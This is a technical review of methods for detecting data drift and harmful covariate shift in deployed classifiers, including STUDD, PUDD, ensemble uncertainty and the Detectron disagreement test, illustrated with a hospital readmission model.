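In the STUDD experiments, the teacher and the student were both random forests with 100 trees, trained on the same inputs. A random forest usually reproduces its training labels almost perfectly, so the student probably learned from nearly the same labels as the teacher. If so, STUDD was close to an ordinary ensemble of two forests that differ only in their random seeds. A student of a different type might disagree with the teacher more often on unfamiliar inputs, but it might also imitate the teacher less well on familiar ones.

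The experiments compared ten strategies on 19 data streams. STUDD worked well on an insect stream with an abrupt drift, where the kappa between its predictions and the true labels was 0.79, compared with 0.56 without retraining. An error monitor with all the labels also scored 0.79. STUDD did worst on a bike-rental stream, where it raised no alarms and its kappa was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the error monitor.

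Compared with the model without retraining, STUDD had a higher kappa on eight of the 19 streams, the same kappa on nine and a lower kappa on two. A tie isn't always a failure, because some streams may have no drift that retraining would help with. On one of the tied streams, every strategy had a perfect score. But among the four label-free monitors, STUDD ranked last in predictive performance, though it needed the fewest labels. The two results are linked, because a monitor that rarely raises an alarm uses few labels whether or not it misses drift.

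The STUDD experiments also tested an error monitor whose labels arrived late or not at all. When half the labels arrived, the error monitor did better than STUDD at every delay tested, up to 4,000 inputs. STUDD was more competitive when fewer labels arrived.

The hospital gets nearly all its labels, after a delay of about 3,000 patients. The experiment suggests that the hospital shouldn't stop monitoring errors just because the labels are late. However, the measure was the model's average performance over a whole stream, which gives little weight to a short period of bad predictions, and a hospital may care a great deal about those 30 days.

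### Retraining after alarms or on a schedule

Most real data streams don't record when a drift occurred, so researchers often judge a detector by how well the model predicts after retraining. A good result can come from well-timed alarms or just from newer training data.

Baier and colleagues addressed this by comparing strategies with the same number of retrainings. One strategy retrained at even intervals, and another retrained at the strongest alarms from KSWIN on the input features. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. ADWIN on errors is a separate comparison because it requires every label and the model could be retrained at every alarm.

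| Stream | No retraining | Even schedule | KSWIN on inputs | Uncertainty Drift Detection | ADWIN on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, abrupt drift | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
| Gas sensors | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Electricity prices | 0.139 | 0.362 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.471 |
| Network attacks | 0.663 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| Average of all eight classification streams | 0.313 | 0.454 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.505 |

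The even schedule achieved more than three quarters of the average improvement over no retraining. Uncertainty Drift Detection did better than the even schedule on all eight streams, so the timing of its alarms helped. It came close to ADWIN on errors without using labels to detect drift. The input monitor did worse on average than the even schedule, perhaps because many of the changes it detected didn't matter to the model.

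The comparison slightly favors the even schedule, which took its number of retrainings from Uncertainty Drift Detection. A hospital would have to choose that number itself. But a schedule is much simpler to run and doesn't depend on drift changing the model's uncertainty.

In the STUDD experiments, a model that retrained after every batch had the best average rank for predictive performance, ahead of even the error monitor with access to all the labels. But it used nearly every label in the stream, while STUDD often used less than a fifth. Its lead therefore reflects the value of additional labels more than the timing of alarms.

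Retraining can also make predictions worse. On an air-quality regression stream, Baier and colleagues measured a typical error of 1.170 without retraining. Uncertainty Drift Detection reduced it slightly, to 1.151, but every other retraining strategy increased it. The worst result, 1.387, came from ADWIN on errors, which had access to all the labels.

Varshney and Torra found something similar on an insect stream with a gradual drift. Without retraining, their two networks were right on about 28% of inputs. When ADWIN monitored their errors and triggered retraining, they were right on only 23% and 24%, and the larger version of the private ensemble reached 24%. But by the Matthews correlation coefficient, the larger network did best with retraining based on all the labels, scoring 0.159 compared with 0.118 without retraining. All these results are poor for six kinds of insect, so the stream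 is weak evidence for or against retraining, but it does show that detecting a drift doesn't guarantee that a model trained on newer data will be better.

### Warnings before the error rate rises

A model's probabilities can change before its errors do. Suppose the hospital's model used to give patients who stayed well a 10% risk of returning and now gives similar patients a 40% risk. With a cutoff of 50%, both forecasts are correct, so the error rate hasn't changed. It will rise if the predicted risks keep increasing.

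Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, use the PU-index to detect such changes. For an input x with the true label y,

PU-index = 1 − (probability the model gave to y).

The index is 0 when a model gives the true outcome a probability of 1, and 1 when it gives that outcome a probability of 0. In the example, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

Unlike the other scores in this section, the PU-index requires the true label. It may give an earlier warning than the error rate, but neither can be computed until the labels arrive.

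Lu and colleagues prove two theorems about histograms of the PU-index. The bins must separate correct predictions from wrong ones. In the proofs, one bin contains all the correct predictions, and the others split the wrong ones.

The first theorem is that two windows of data with identical histograms have the same error rate. This follows from the choice of bins, because the error rate is one minus the share of inputs in the bin for correct predictions. Any change in the error rate therefore changes the histogram.

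The second theorem states that two windows can have the same error rate but different histograms. In the proof's example, half the inputs in the first window have an index of at most 0.1 and half have one above 0.9. In the second window, half are between 0.1 and 0.2 and half are between 0.8 and 0.9. With two classes, an index above 0.5 means a wrong prediction, so the error rate is 50% in both windows, but the model is less confident in the second.

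Lu and colleagues conclude that the PU-index is at least as sensitive as the error rate. This is true of exact proportions, but a detector must estimate them from a limited sample and allow for chance variation.

### The chi-square test

The PUDD detector compares an older and a newer window with a chi-square test. It divides the correct predictions into several bins and puts all the wrong ones in a single bin. The proofs use the reverse arrangement, but the first theorem still holds because no bin mixes correct and wrong predictions.

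PUDD counts the inputs from each window in each bin. If O is an observed count, the expected count if nothing has changed is

E = (inputs in the window × inputs in the bin) / all inputs,

and the test statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

summed over every bin in both windows. A large value means that the two histograms differ by more than chance would usually explain.

The additional bins can make the test less sensitive to a change in the error rate. Suppose each window has 1,000 patients, and the number of errors rises from 100 to 150. A test with only two bins, correct and wrong, gives χ² = 11.4, which is above the limit of 10.8 for a significance level of 0.001 and triggers an alarm. If PUDD divides the correct predictions into five bins, and their distribution among those bins hasn't changed, the statistic is still 11.4. But the limit for six bins is 20.5, so PUDD would miss the increase.

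PUDD also runs a test at every boundary between older and newer batches since the last alarm. It raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below the chosen threshold. Lu and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, and they acknowledge that the threshold limits false alarms only within each test. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. At 0.1, chance alone could easily trigger an alarm after a few dozen tests.

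### Whether an early warning is needed

Lu and colleagues consider the objection that drift isn't worth detecting if the error rate hasn't changed. They reply that the chi-square test separates meaningful changes from minor fluctuations, and that users can lower the threshold if they want fewer false alarms.

This only partly answers the objection. The test can rule out many random fluctuations, but a statistically significant change can still be harmless. If the predicted risk for patients who stay well rises from 10% to 40%, the histogram changes, but the hospital's yes-or-no forecasts are as accurate as before. With enough patients, this change would trigger an alarm even at a strict threshold.

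Kuncheva's third reason is a better defense. A change that leaves the old model's accuracy intact may still make a more accurate model possible. The hospital might also care about the probabilities themselves. If it has time to call only the 50 patients with the highest predicted risks, a change in the predictions could change whom it calls, even if no patient's risk crosses 50%.

Sethi and Kantardzic take nearly the opposite view and consider an early rise in average uncertainty a disadvantage, because it would cause alarms while the model was still accurate. They created data with 20 features, of which 15 were relevant to the prediction, and shifted more and more of the features for one class. Average uncertainty began to rise when the first relevant feature shifted. Margin density stayed at zero until six had shifted. The error rate stayed at zero until seven had shifted, then jumped to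 50%.

Whether the rise is a useful warning depends on how far the drift goes. If the drift had stopped after three relevant features, the hospital would have retrained its model for nothing, but if it had continued to seven, an alarm at the first feature would have given the hospital time to prepare. Neither average uncertainty nor the PU-index can distinguish these cases when the alarm sounds. An early alarm makes the most sense if checking it takes little effort and a period of bad predictions would do a lot of harm.

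Lu and colleagues compared PUDD with seven other detectors by measuring the accuracy of models after retraining. They used eight data streams and three kinds of classifier, for a total of 24 cases. Classifiers were most accurate with PUDD in 17 cases when they learned from every new batch and in 15 when they retrained only after alarms. The experiments didn't measure the time between an alarm and a rise in errors, so they don't settle how much warning PUDD gives.

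Those totals count a win for any of PUDD's three thresholds, while each competing detector had only one setting. The most successful threshold, 0.00001, won eight of the 24 cases under each training method. PUDD did badly in some cases. On electricity prices, with a naive Bayes classifier that retrained only after alarms, PUDD's accuracy was 59% to 63%, depending on the threshold, compared with 70% for the Page-Hinkley test.

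## What an ensemble adds to one model's confidence

The hospital can get an uncertainty score from a single network. The network gives each patient a probability of returning, and the hospital can pass the entropy of that probability to ADWIN. Training more networks makes sense only if their combined score detects drift better than one network's score.

### Five uncertainty scores on seven streams

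Winter and colleagues kept the change detector the same and varied the source of the uncertainty. They compared five methods:

- one ordinary network;
- one network with dropout left on for 100 passes per input;
- an ensemble of three networks trained with different seeds;
- SWAG, with 100 sets of weights per prediction;
- activation shaping (ASH), which sets 60% of the activations in a late layer of a single network to zero.

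In each case, ADWIN received the predictive entropy.

The seven streams contain real data. One has chemical sensor readings for identifying six gases, one covers electricity prices, and one (Rialto) has time-lapse images in changing weather. The other four are insect streams with artificial drift. Each method trained on the first 5% of a stream. After every alarm, it retrained on that 5% plus the latest 1% of the stream. The experiment ran with five random seeds.

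On the gas stream, retraining after alarms raised the Matthews correlation coefficient from 0.245 to 0.492 for the ensemble and from 0.273 to 0.455 for the single network. The table gives the coefficients with retraining for every stream. The last column shows SWAG retrained the same number of times at even intervals.

| Stream | ADWIN's δ | One network | Dropout | Ensemble | SWAG | ASH | SWAG, even schedule |
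|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.460 | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| Electricity prices | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.424 | 0.421 | 0.405 | 0.419 | 0.438 | 0.346 |
| Rialto | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.537 | 0.553 | 0.527 | 0.540 | 0.539 | 0.555 |
| Insects, abrupt | 0.002 | 0.519 | 0.509 | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.508 | 0.459 |
| Insects, incremental | 0.002 | 0.241 | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.231 | 0.301 |
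| Insects, incremental and abrupt | 0.1 | 0.530 | 0.525 | 0.518 | 0.445 | 0.531 | 0.483 |
| Insects, incremental and recurring | 0.1 | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.236 | 0.302 | 0.243 | 0.344 |
| Average | | 0.423 | 0.422 | 0.417 | 0.426 | 0.421 | 0.411 |

None of the five methods was clearly best. The ensemble had the lowest average, but the differences are tiny. It did better than the single network only on the gas stream, and even that lead is uncertain, because the gap of 0.037 is about one standard deviation of either method's results across seeds and because the ensemble retrained 50 times, compared with 36 for the single network.

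Adding members didn't help either. In a tuning run with one seed, ensembles of three, five and seven networks averaged 0.418, 0.414 and 0.420, while the running time rose from 12,912 to 31,092 seconds.

Winter and colleagues had expected better calibration to improve drift detection. SWAG was much better calibrated than the other methods on six of the seven streams, but its predictions after retraining were hardly better overall. One likely reason is that ADWIN compares a score only with its own earlier values, so constant overconfidence doesn't hide a change.

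The experiment provides little evidence about disagreement itself. A single network's entropy is close to the average entropy of the ensemble's members, so when mutual information is small, the ensemble's predictive entropy will behave almost identically to the single network's. The experiment did not include runs of ADWIN on mutual information or variance, so either might have done better or worse.

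### ADWIN's settings and the timing of alarms

ADWIN's δ ranged from 0.1 on three of the streams to 10⁻²⁰ on Rialto. Möller (2022), in the master's thesis *Ensemble-basiertes Handling von Concept Drifts durch Messung der Modell-Unsicherheit*, which also combines ensembles with ADWIN, describes a search that can produce such values. The search, which resembles that of Baier and colleagues, starts with 0.1 and 0.01 and lowers δ until an early part of the stream gives the chosen number of alarms. Möller's values match those of Winter and colleagues on five of the six streams they share, so Winter and colleagues probably used a similar procedure.

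A tenfold change in δ has a modest effect, but the range from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰ covers 19 factors of ten. With 500 scores on each side of a split and a variance of 0.01, ADWIN's variance-based threshold is 0.033 at δ = 0.1 and 0.19 at δ = 10⁻²⁰, so a monitor with the smaller δ needs a change almost six times as large.

Taken literally, a δ of 10⁻²⁰ should practically rule out false alarms, yet the five methods each raised between 43 and 52 alarms on Rialto. The weather may have changed that often, but neighboring images in a time-lapse also resemble each other, which violates ADWIN's assumption that scores are independent. Either way, δ can't be read as a false-alarm probability here. Someone has to set it for each stream, and the hospital would have to guess how many drifts its early data contain.

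Retraining on the even schedule in the table tests whether the timing of the alarms matters. It clearly beat retraining at SWAG's detected drift points on the incremental-abrupt and incremental-recurring insect streams, and was slightly better on Rialto. Retraining at the detected points was clearly better on gas, electricity and the abrupt insect stream. Measured from SWAG's average of 0.293 without retraining, the even schedule achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement that retraining after alarms did.

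This supports uncertainty-based alarms less strongly than the results of Baier and colleagues, whose Uncertainty Drift Detection beat an even schedule on every classification stream. Winter and colleagues ran the check only with SWAG. Möller ran it with ensembles, where alarms beat an even schedule on six of seven classification streams and tied on the seventh, though the thesis reports the most successful setup for each stream.

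### Why accuracy after retraining is an indirect measure

Accuracy after retraining depends on when the alarms occur, how good the model was to begin with, and how many labels the alarms lead to.

On the incremental insect stream, SWAG had a coefficient of 0.301, against 0.241 for the single network, but it also scored 0.301 on the even schedule. The timing of its alarms therefore can't explain the lead, so the lead isn't evidence of better detection.

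The number of labels matters most when alarms are frequent. Each of the ensemble's 50 alarms on the gas stream brought in the latest 1% of the data, which could add up to half of all the labels. The stream has 13,910 inputs, so there was an alarm about every 260 inputs, and the experiment partly measures the value of near-constant retraining.

In the thesis, Möller compared ensembles of five or ten networks with the published results of Uncertainty Drift Detection, and the ensembles had a higher Matthews correlation coefficient on all seven classification streams. On the network-attack stream, the ensemble scored 0.99 and Uncertainty Drift Detection scored 0.96. But the ensemble raised no alarms on that stream and never retrained, so its lead did not come from detecting drift. On the insect stream with recurring drift, the ensemble scored 0.61 when alarms triggered retraining and 0.53 when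 it retrained on an even schedule, while Uncertainty Drift Detection scored 0.21. Most of that gap must also come from something other than the timing of alarms. Möller acknowledges that ensembles tend to predict better than single models anyway.

Möller could measure detection directly on synthetic streams, where the timing of the drifts is known. On a regression stream with three real drifts, the ensemble took an average of 100 inputs to detect each one, compared with a published 133 for Uncertainty Drift Detection. But it also raised alarms at two changes in the inputs that didn't affect their relation to the labels, which the earlier method had not flagged. On a classification stream with abrupt drifts, the ensemble raised no false alarms but took about 420 inputs to detect a drift, compared with 247 for the earlier method.

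An ensemble also lets the user retrain only some of its members. Möller tried retraining only the most uncertain member after each alarm. This often made the next alarm come sooner, but predictions were usually worse, and on the recurring insect stream the coefficient fell from 0.61 to 0.30.

An average over a whole stream, as in the STUDD experiments, can also hide a real improvement in detection. The abrupt insect stream has five temperature changes in 52,848 inputs. If an ensemble cut the detection delay there from 400 inputs to 100, the faster alarms would affect at most 1,500 predictions, or 3% of the stream, so the coefficient would barely change. But a hospital with 100 discharges a day would learn of each drift three days sooner.

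A fairer experiment would attach different monitors to the same deployed model, count missed drifts and false alarms, and measure detection delays. Winter and colleagues' results show that useful retraining doesn't require an ensemble, but they don't rule out that an ensemble detects drift faster.

### Ensembles on shifted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) provides much of the case for ensembles. It tested how reliable uncertainty estimates remain when the data change, applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate under shift, and their calibration worsened least under strong distortion. On CIFAR-10, the upper quartile of the calibration error across all distortions was 0.288 for a single network, 0.174 with dropout and 0.110 for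 the ensemble. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit.

A monitor needs uncertainty to rise when the data change. In the benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues trained text classifiers on ten newsgroups and then gave them posts from ten others. Only the ensemble's predictive entropy was consistently higher on the unfamiliar posts.

The advantage was smaller on data that resemble patient records. The benchmark included a test on online advertisements with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and simulated drift by replacing categories at random. At most levels of drift, the ensemble was best at ranking the ads by their chance of a click. But its median calibration error was 0.100, about the same as the single network's 0.097, while dropout's was lower, at 0.085. When more than 60% of the categories were random, dropout's probabilities were also more accurate overall than the ensemble's.

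These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Winter and colleagues. The benchmark measures the quality of uncertainty estimates for individual inputs, while ADWIN averages uncertainty over hundreds of inputs. A single network's entropy may be a poor measure of uncertainty for any one patient, but its average may still shift enough to trigger an alarm.

### One larger network instead of several

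An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one of its members, so its advantage could come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in a single network. The larger network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong shifts.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with larger networks of the same accuracy. An ensemble of four small networks had the same average error as one network four times as wide, both on CIFAR-10 and on a newly collected counterpart. Both improved on a single small network for much the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the old data and 0.76 on the new. More generally, a model's accuracy on old data predicted its accuracy on new data equally well for ensembles and single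 networks. The two studies are compatible if doubling the filters wasn't enough to match ten networks.

Abe and colleagues also used the variance split to separate disagreement from the members' own average uncertainty. They evaluated 13 ensembles of five networks each on familiar and shifted images. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, but it was nearly the same when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

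An invented example shows what this means for a monitor. Suppose patients come in two groups:

| | Average uncertainty of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Unclear cases | 0.40 | 0.05 |

If unclear cases rise from 20% of patients to 50%, average disagreement rises from 0.018 to 0.030, and an alarm would be correct. But the members' own uncertainty also rises, from 0.16 to 0.25, so the hospital could have detected the change with one network.

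This seriously challenges the idea that disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs that a single network would miss. Disagreement can still be a useful signal, because it still rises, and in the example it rises by a larger proportion than the members' uncertainty. Which score raises an alarm sooner depends on how much each varies between patients, and Abe and colleagues didn't test change detectors.

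A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) covers regression models that combine random features and have more features than training examples. It proves that an infinitely large ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members then measures how far a model of limited width is expected to be from the infinitely wide one. This variance reflects the effect of adding capacity and generally doesn't measure what the training data leave unknown.

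Both results concern models large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Abe and colleagues warn that theirs may not apply to random forests or boosted trees.

More recent comparisons between ensembles and single models had mixed results. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tested a single network designed to represent several opinions in one pass. The network scored 91.6 out of 100 at telling photos of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, against 84.8 for an ensemble of five, but the two were almost equal when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), a method that needs only one trained network scored lower than three of four five-member ensemble methods on all five sets of unfamiliar images. On the house numbers, it scored 0.885, while the best ensemble method scored 0.943 with five members and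 0.953 with ten.

### Disagreement shrinks in larger models

If the hospital does monitor disagreement, larger members can weaken the signal. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) starts with a case where the reason is clear, dividing 24 trained networks into groups, averaging the predictions within each group, and measuring the disagreement between the groups. As the groups get larger, their averages become more alike. For independent members, the variance between group averages is the variance between individual members divided by the group size, so averages over groups of 12 have a twelfth of the variance of individual networks.

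Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. Mutual information, which here measures disagreement between the groups, fell toward zero as the groups grew, even on pictures of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen in training. It also became gradually less useful for distinguishing those pictures from familiar ones. The networks still disagreed, but their disagreement was mostly within the groups, where averaging hides it.

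The same thing happened with random forests. A forest is itself an average over many trees, so a hospital with several forests should expect them to disagree very little. It would get a stronger signal from disagreement among the individual trees. This may help explain why STUDD, which compared two forests of 100 trees each, raised so few alarms.

Wider networks show a similar pattern. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and made the networks up to 64 times as wide. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree, fell on both digits and unfamiliar images. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network works like an ensemble internally and averages over its own parts. In support of this, Kirsch trained masks to pick out ten different parts of one wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement. Kirsch notes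 that other explanations remain possible.

Lower disagreement doesn't always mean worse detection. On the digits, the average gap in mutual information between familiar and unfamiliar images shrank, but ranking images by mutual information placed the unfamiliar ones above the familiar ones slightly more reliably. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath had earlier found that detection became significantly worse with similar networks on CIFAR-10.

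### The cost of more models

Winter and colleagues trained and ran the three members of their ensemble one after another, which took 15,653 seconds in total, compared with 6,821 for the single network and 7,339 for dropout. Running the members in parallel would have saved time but required more hardware.

Dropout added little time even though it made 100 predictions for every input. Ovadia and colleagues point out that k passes with dropout take as much computation as one pass through each of k networks. Dropout was still much faster than the ensemble, which suggests that training took most of the time in these experiments. An ensemble has to train and store every member, while dropout needs only one network.

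For a hospital with 100 discharges a day and a small model, the extra predictions take almost no compute. Its staff would mainly notice the additional work of training, checking and replacing several models whenever one needs an update.

Training several large networks takes a lot of compute, so developers look for ways to share the training among ensemble members. To save compute, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for uncertainty estimation, fine-tuned one copy of the language model BERT and trained three small classifiers on top of it, instead of training three separate copies. This ensemble still did best overall in the paper's text-classification test, but its members can differ only in their classifiers.

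An ensemble whose members share too many weights can lose its advantage over a single network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, with a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10, distorted versions of the same images, and images of house numbers. The ordinary ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated, and it separated familiar from unfamiliar images most clearly. Dropout had some of the same benefits and used fewer resources, while BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network.

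## Training models to disagree on new data

The members of an ordinary ensemble disagree only because of differences in their random seeds and training samples. If they all learned the same shortcut, they can agree about new patients and all be wrong. A monitor can instead train extra models to disagree with the deployed model on the new patients while still fitting the old records. If such models are easy to find, the old records weren't enough to determine what to predict for the new patients.

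### Why easy disagreement is a warning

Suppose the hospital's training data contains patients with an abnormal kidney test who nearly always had several earlier admissions, and most of them returned. One model might rely on the kidney test and another on the earlier admissions, and both would be accurate. Then the hospital starts admitting patients with abnormal kidney tests and no earlier admissions. The first model predicts that they will return, and the second predicts that they won't. One model must be wrong about each patient, but there is no way to tell which from the old records.

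If the new patients resemble those in the training data, a model that reverses the deployed model's forecasts for the new patients will tend to reverse them for similar patients in the training data too. It will then be less accurate on the training data than the deployed model is.

These extra models are critics, like the one in Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, and a critic can be wrong when it disagrees with the deployed model. The deployed model may be the one that relies on the correct feature, in which case its accuracy hasn't changed. So if critics can easily be trained to disagree with the deployed model on the new patients, its accuracy on those patients is uncertain but hasn't necessarily fallen.

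### How Detectron trains its critics

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, the best-known test of this kind, for use on small samples of new data. Detectron adapts Rejectron, an algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020 for classifiers that may decline to answer.

A critic must belong to the same class of models as the deployed model, perform about as well on unseen old data, and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. Training a critic is simple when there are only two possible outcomes. The hospital reverses the deployed model's forecasts for the new patients and uses them as those patients' labels, then trains the critic on the new patients together with the old records and their true labels.

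With more than two classes, "anything but this answer" is harder to express as a training target. Let f(x) be the deployed model's answer for an input x, let g_c(x) be the probability that the critic gives to class c, and let C be the number of classes. Detectron's disagreement loss is

disagreement loss = −(1/(C − 1)) · Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} ln g_c(x).

The loss is lowest when the critic gives no probability to the deployed model's answer and spreads it evenly over the other classes. For ten classes, the minimum is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. A critic that agrees with the deployed model has a loss of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so it can always lower its loss by changing its answer.

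Maximizing the ordinary loss for the deployed model's answer would also push the critic away from that answer, but it makes training unstable because the loss grows without limit as the critic's probability for the answer approaches zero.

The complete training objective is

total loss = Σ_old ordinary loss + λ · Σ_new disagreement loss, with λ = 1/(|Q| + 1),

where |Q| is the number of new inputs. (Detectron also divides by the total number of inputs, which doesn't affect the best critic.)

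The weight λ gives the old data priority. Suppose there are 50 new patients, so λ = 1/51. The critic scores one point for each old record it gets right and λ points for each new patient on whom it disagrees. Disagreeing on all 50 scores 50/51 of a point, which is less than the one point it loses by getting one more old record wrong. Rejectron enforces the same priority by copying the training data, so that n records become n². A hospital's 10,000 records would become 100 million.

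This argument is based on counts of right and wrong answers, but the actual losses depend on probabilities. A critic can become slightly less confident about many old records without getting any of them wrong, so λ alone doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore also stop training if the critic's performance on held-out old data drops by more than 5%.

Detectron also works with decision trees. Gradient descent can't train trees, so Detectron makes one copy of each new input for every class except the one the deployed model predicted. It labels each copy with a different one of those classes and gives it a weight of 1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.

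### A flaw in the loss with more than two classes

Marchant and colleagues proved that earlier substitutes for counting disagreements can miss the worst critic, and they include Detectron's loss among these substitutes. To see the problem, suppose the deployed model is right on some input, and let a and b be the total weights of the old and new data at that input. If the critic is free to choose any probabilities, it minimizes the loss by giving the deployed model's answer a probability of a/(a + b) and each of the other C − 1 classes a probability of b/((C − 1)(a + b)).

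Ideally, the critic would disagree whenever b is larger than a. With Detectron's loss, it disagrees only when b is more than C − 1 times as large as a, because the other classes share the remaining probability. With ten classes, the weight of the new data (b) must be more than nine times that of the old data (a).

Marchant and colleagues found that the test detected shift at a higher rate with their replacement loss. The flaw doesn't affect a readmission forecast, which has only two classes.

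### The calibration runs and the quantile test

A flexible network can learn to disagree on almost any 50 patients by memorizing them. The share of patients on whom the critics disagree is therefore meaningless by itself, and Detectron compares it with the share that critics reach on old patients under the same conditions:

1. The hospital sets aside old records that it used neither to train the deployed model nor to check the critics.
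2. It draws 50 of these records, the same number as there are new patients, and trains a critic to disagree on them.
3. It removes the patients on whom the critic disagrees and trains another critic on those that remain, up to a maximum of five critics.
4. It records the share of the 50 patients on whom at least one critic disagreed.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a hundred times with different patients and random seeds, and takes the 95th percentile of the shares as the threshold.
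6. It trains up to five critics on the 50 new patients in exactly the same way and raises an alarm if their share exceeds the threshold.

Suppose that in 95 of the 100 calibration runs, the critics disagreed on at most 20 of the 50 old patients. If they disagree on 31 of the new ones, the hospital raises an alarm.

Calibration can require training up to 500 critics, but the hospital can do this before it deploys the model. Each later test requires training at most five more. Ginsberg and colleagues start each neural critic from the deployed network's weights, so it needs little further training.

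With a hundred calibration runs, the threshold is only an estimate. If the shares had no ties, a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate could easily give a rate from 2% to 10%. With ten patients, the share has only 11 possible values, and the resulting ties make the test raise alarms less often than intended.

A second version of Detectron uses entropy. It averages the probabilities from the deployed model and its critics for each patient and computes the entropy of that average. It then uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance to compare the new patients' entropies with those from the calibration runs. The same critics produce all the entropies in a sample, so the entropies aren't independent and the usual p-value can be wrong. Detectron therefore sets its threshold at the p-value that only 5% of the calibration runs fall below.

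Ginsberg and colleagues also prove that disagreement can reveal a shift without calibration runs. If nothing has changed, a critic is as likely to disagree more often on a fresh sample of new patients as on an equally large sample of old ones. Because ties are possible, each probability must be below one half. For samples of ten, the limit is 0.41, so a higher probability implies a shift. But to use this result, the hospital would have to keep some new patients out of the critic's training, and with only 50 it can't spare many. Detectron therefore trains and tests its critics on the same patients and relies on the calibration runs to correct for the overlap.

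### When to stop training

Training the critics for too long ruins the test. In an experiment with 100 images, about ten training batches were enough to tell new data from old almost perfectly. The gap in disagreement between the two sets was largest after about 50 batches, then shrank because the critics eventually learned to disagree on everything in both.

Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when critics disagree on roughly half of the old sample, so that the rate on the new sample can still be higher. The hospital can choose this stopping point from old records alone, but it must then use the same training procedure for the new patients.

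### Detectron's results

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that lowered performance. A network's accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. On Camelyon17, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% when the tissue images came from a different hospital. The third test used records of patients with suspected heart disease. Boosted trees (decision trees that correct one another's errors) were trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary. Their AUC was 0.88 on similar patients and 0.70 on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

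The table shows the share of 100 trials in which each method detected the shift, using 10 or 50 new inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
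| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| One model's output probabilities (BBSD) | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| One model's internal features (relative Mahalanobis) | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% | 11% | 66% |
| Classifier that separates old from new (CTST) | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| Learned distance between samples (MMD-D) | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |
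| Generative models of the inputs (H-divergence) | 2% | 4% | 3% | 23% | 15% | 37% |

The largest gap between Detectron and the ordinary ensemble is on Camelyon17. With 50 images, Detectron's disagreement detected the shift in 96% of trials and the ensemble's disagreement in only 13%, although the network's accuracy had fallen by 12 points. The ensemble's disagreement was the share of images on which its five networks didn't all agree. The ensemble's entropy detected the shift in 82% of trials, so the networks' probabilities had changed much more than their votes.

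The five networks were probably too similar, because all their layers except the last started from the same ImageNet weights. De Jong and colleagues found that networks trained this way disagree much less. But the CIFAR-10 ensemble started from the same kind of weights, and its disagreement still revealed the shift in 74% of trials, so the shared starting point can't be the only reason.

Detectron's main advantage is that it needs few inputs. With ten images from Camelyon17, it reached 97%, while the best competing method reached 42%. With 50 images, two methods that use a single model's outputs or features came within about 10 points of it. On the heart data, the classifier that separates old from new patients caught up with Detectron at about 40 patients, and three other methods did so at about 100. A hospital with 100 discharges a day would get an alarm within a few hours instead of the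 next day, and a clinic with ten patients a week would benefit much more.

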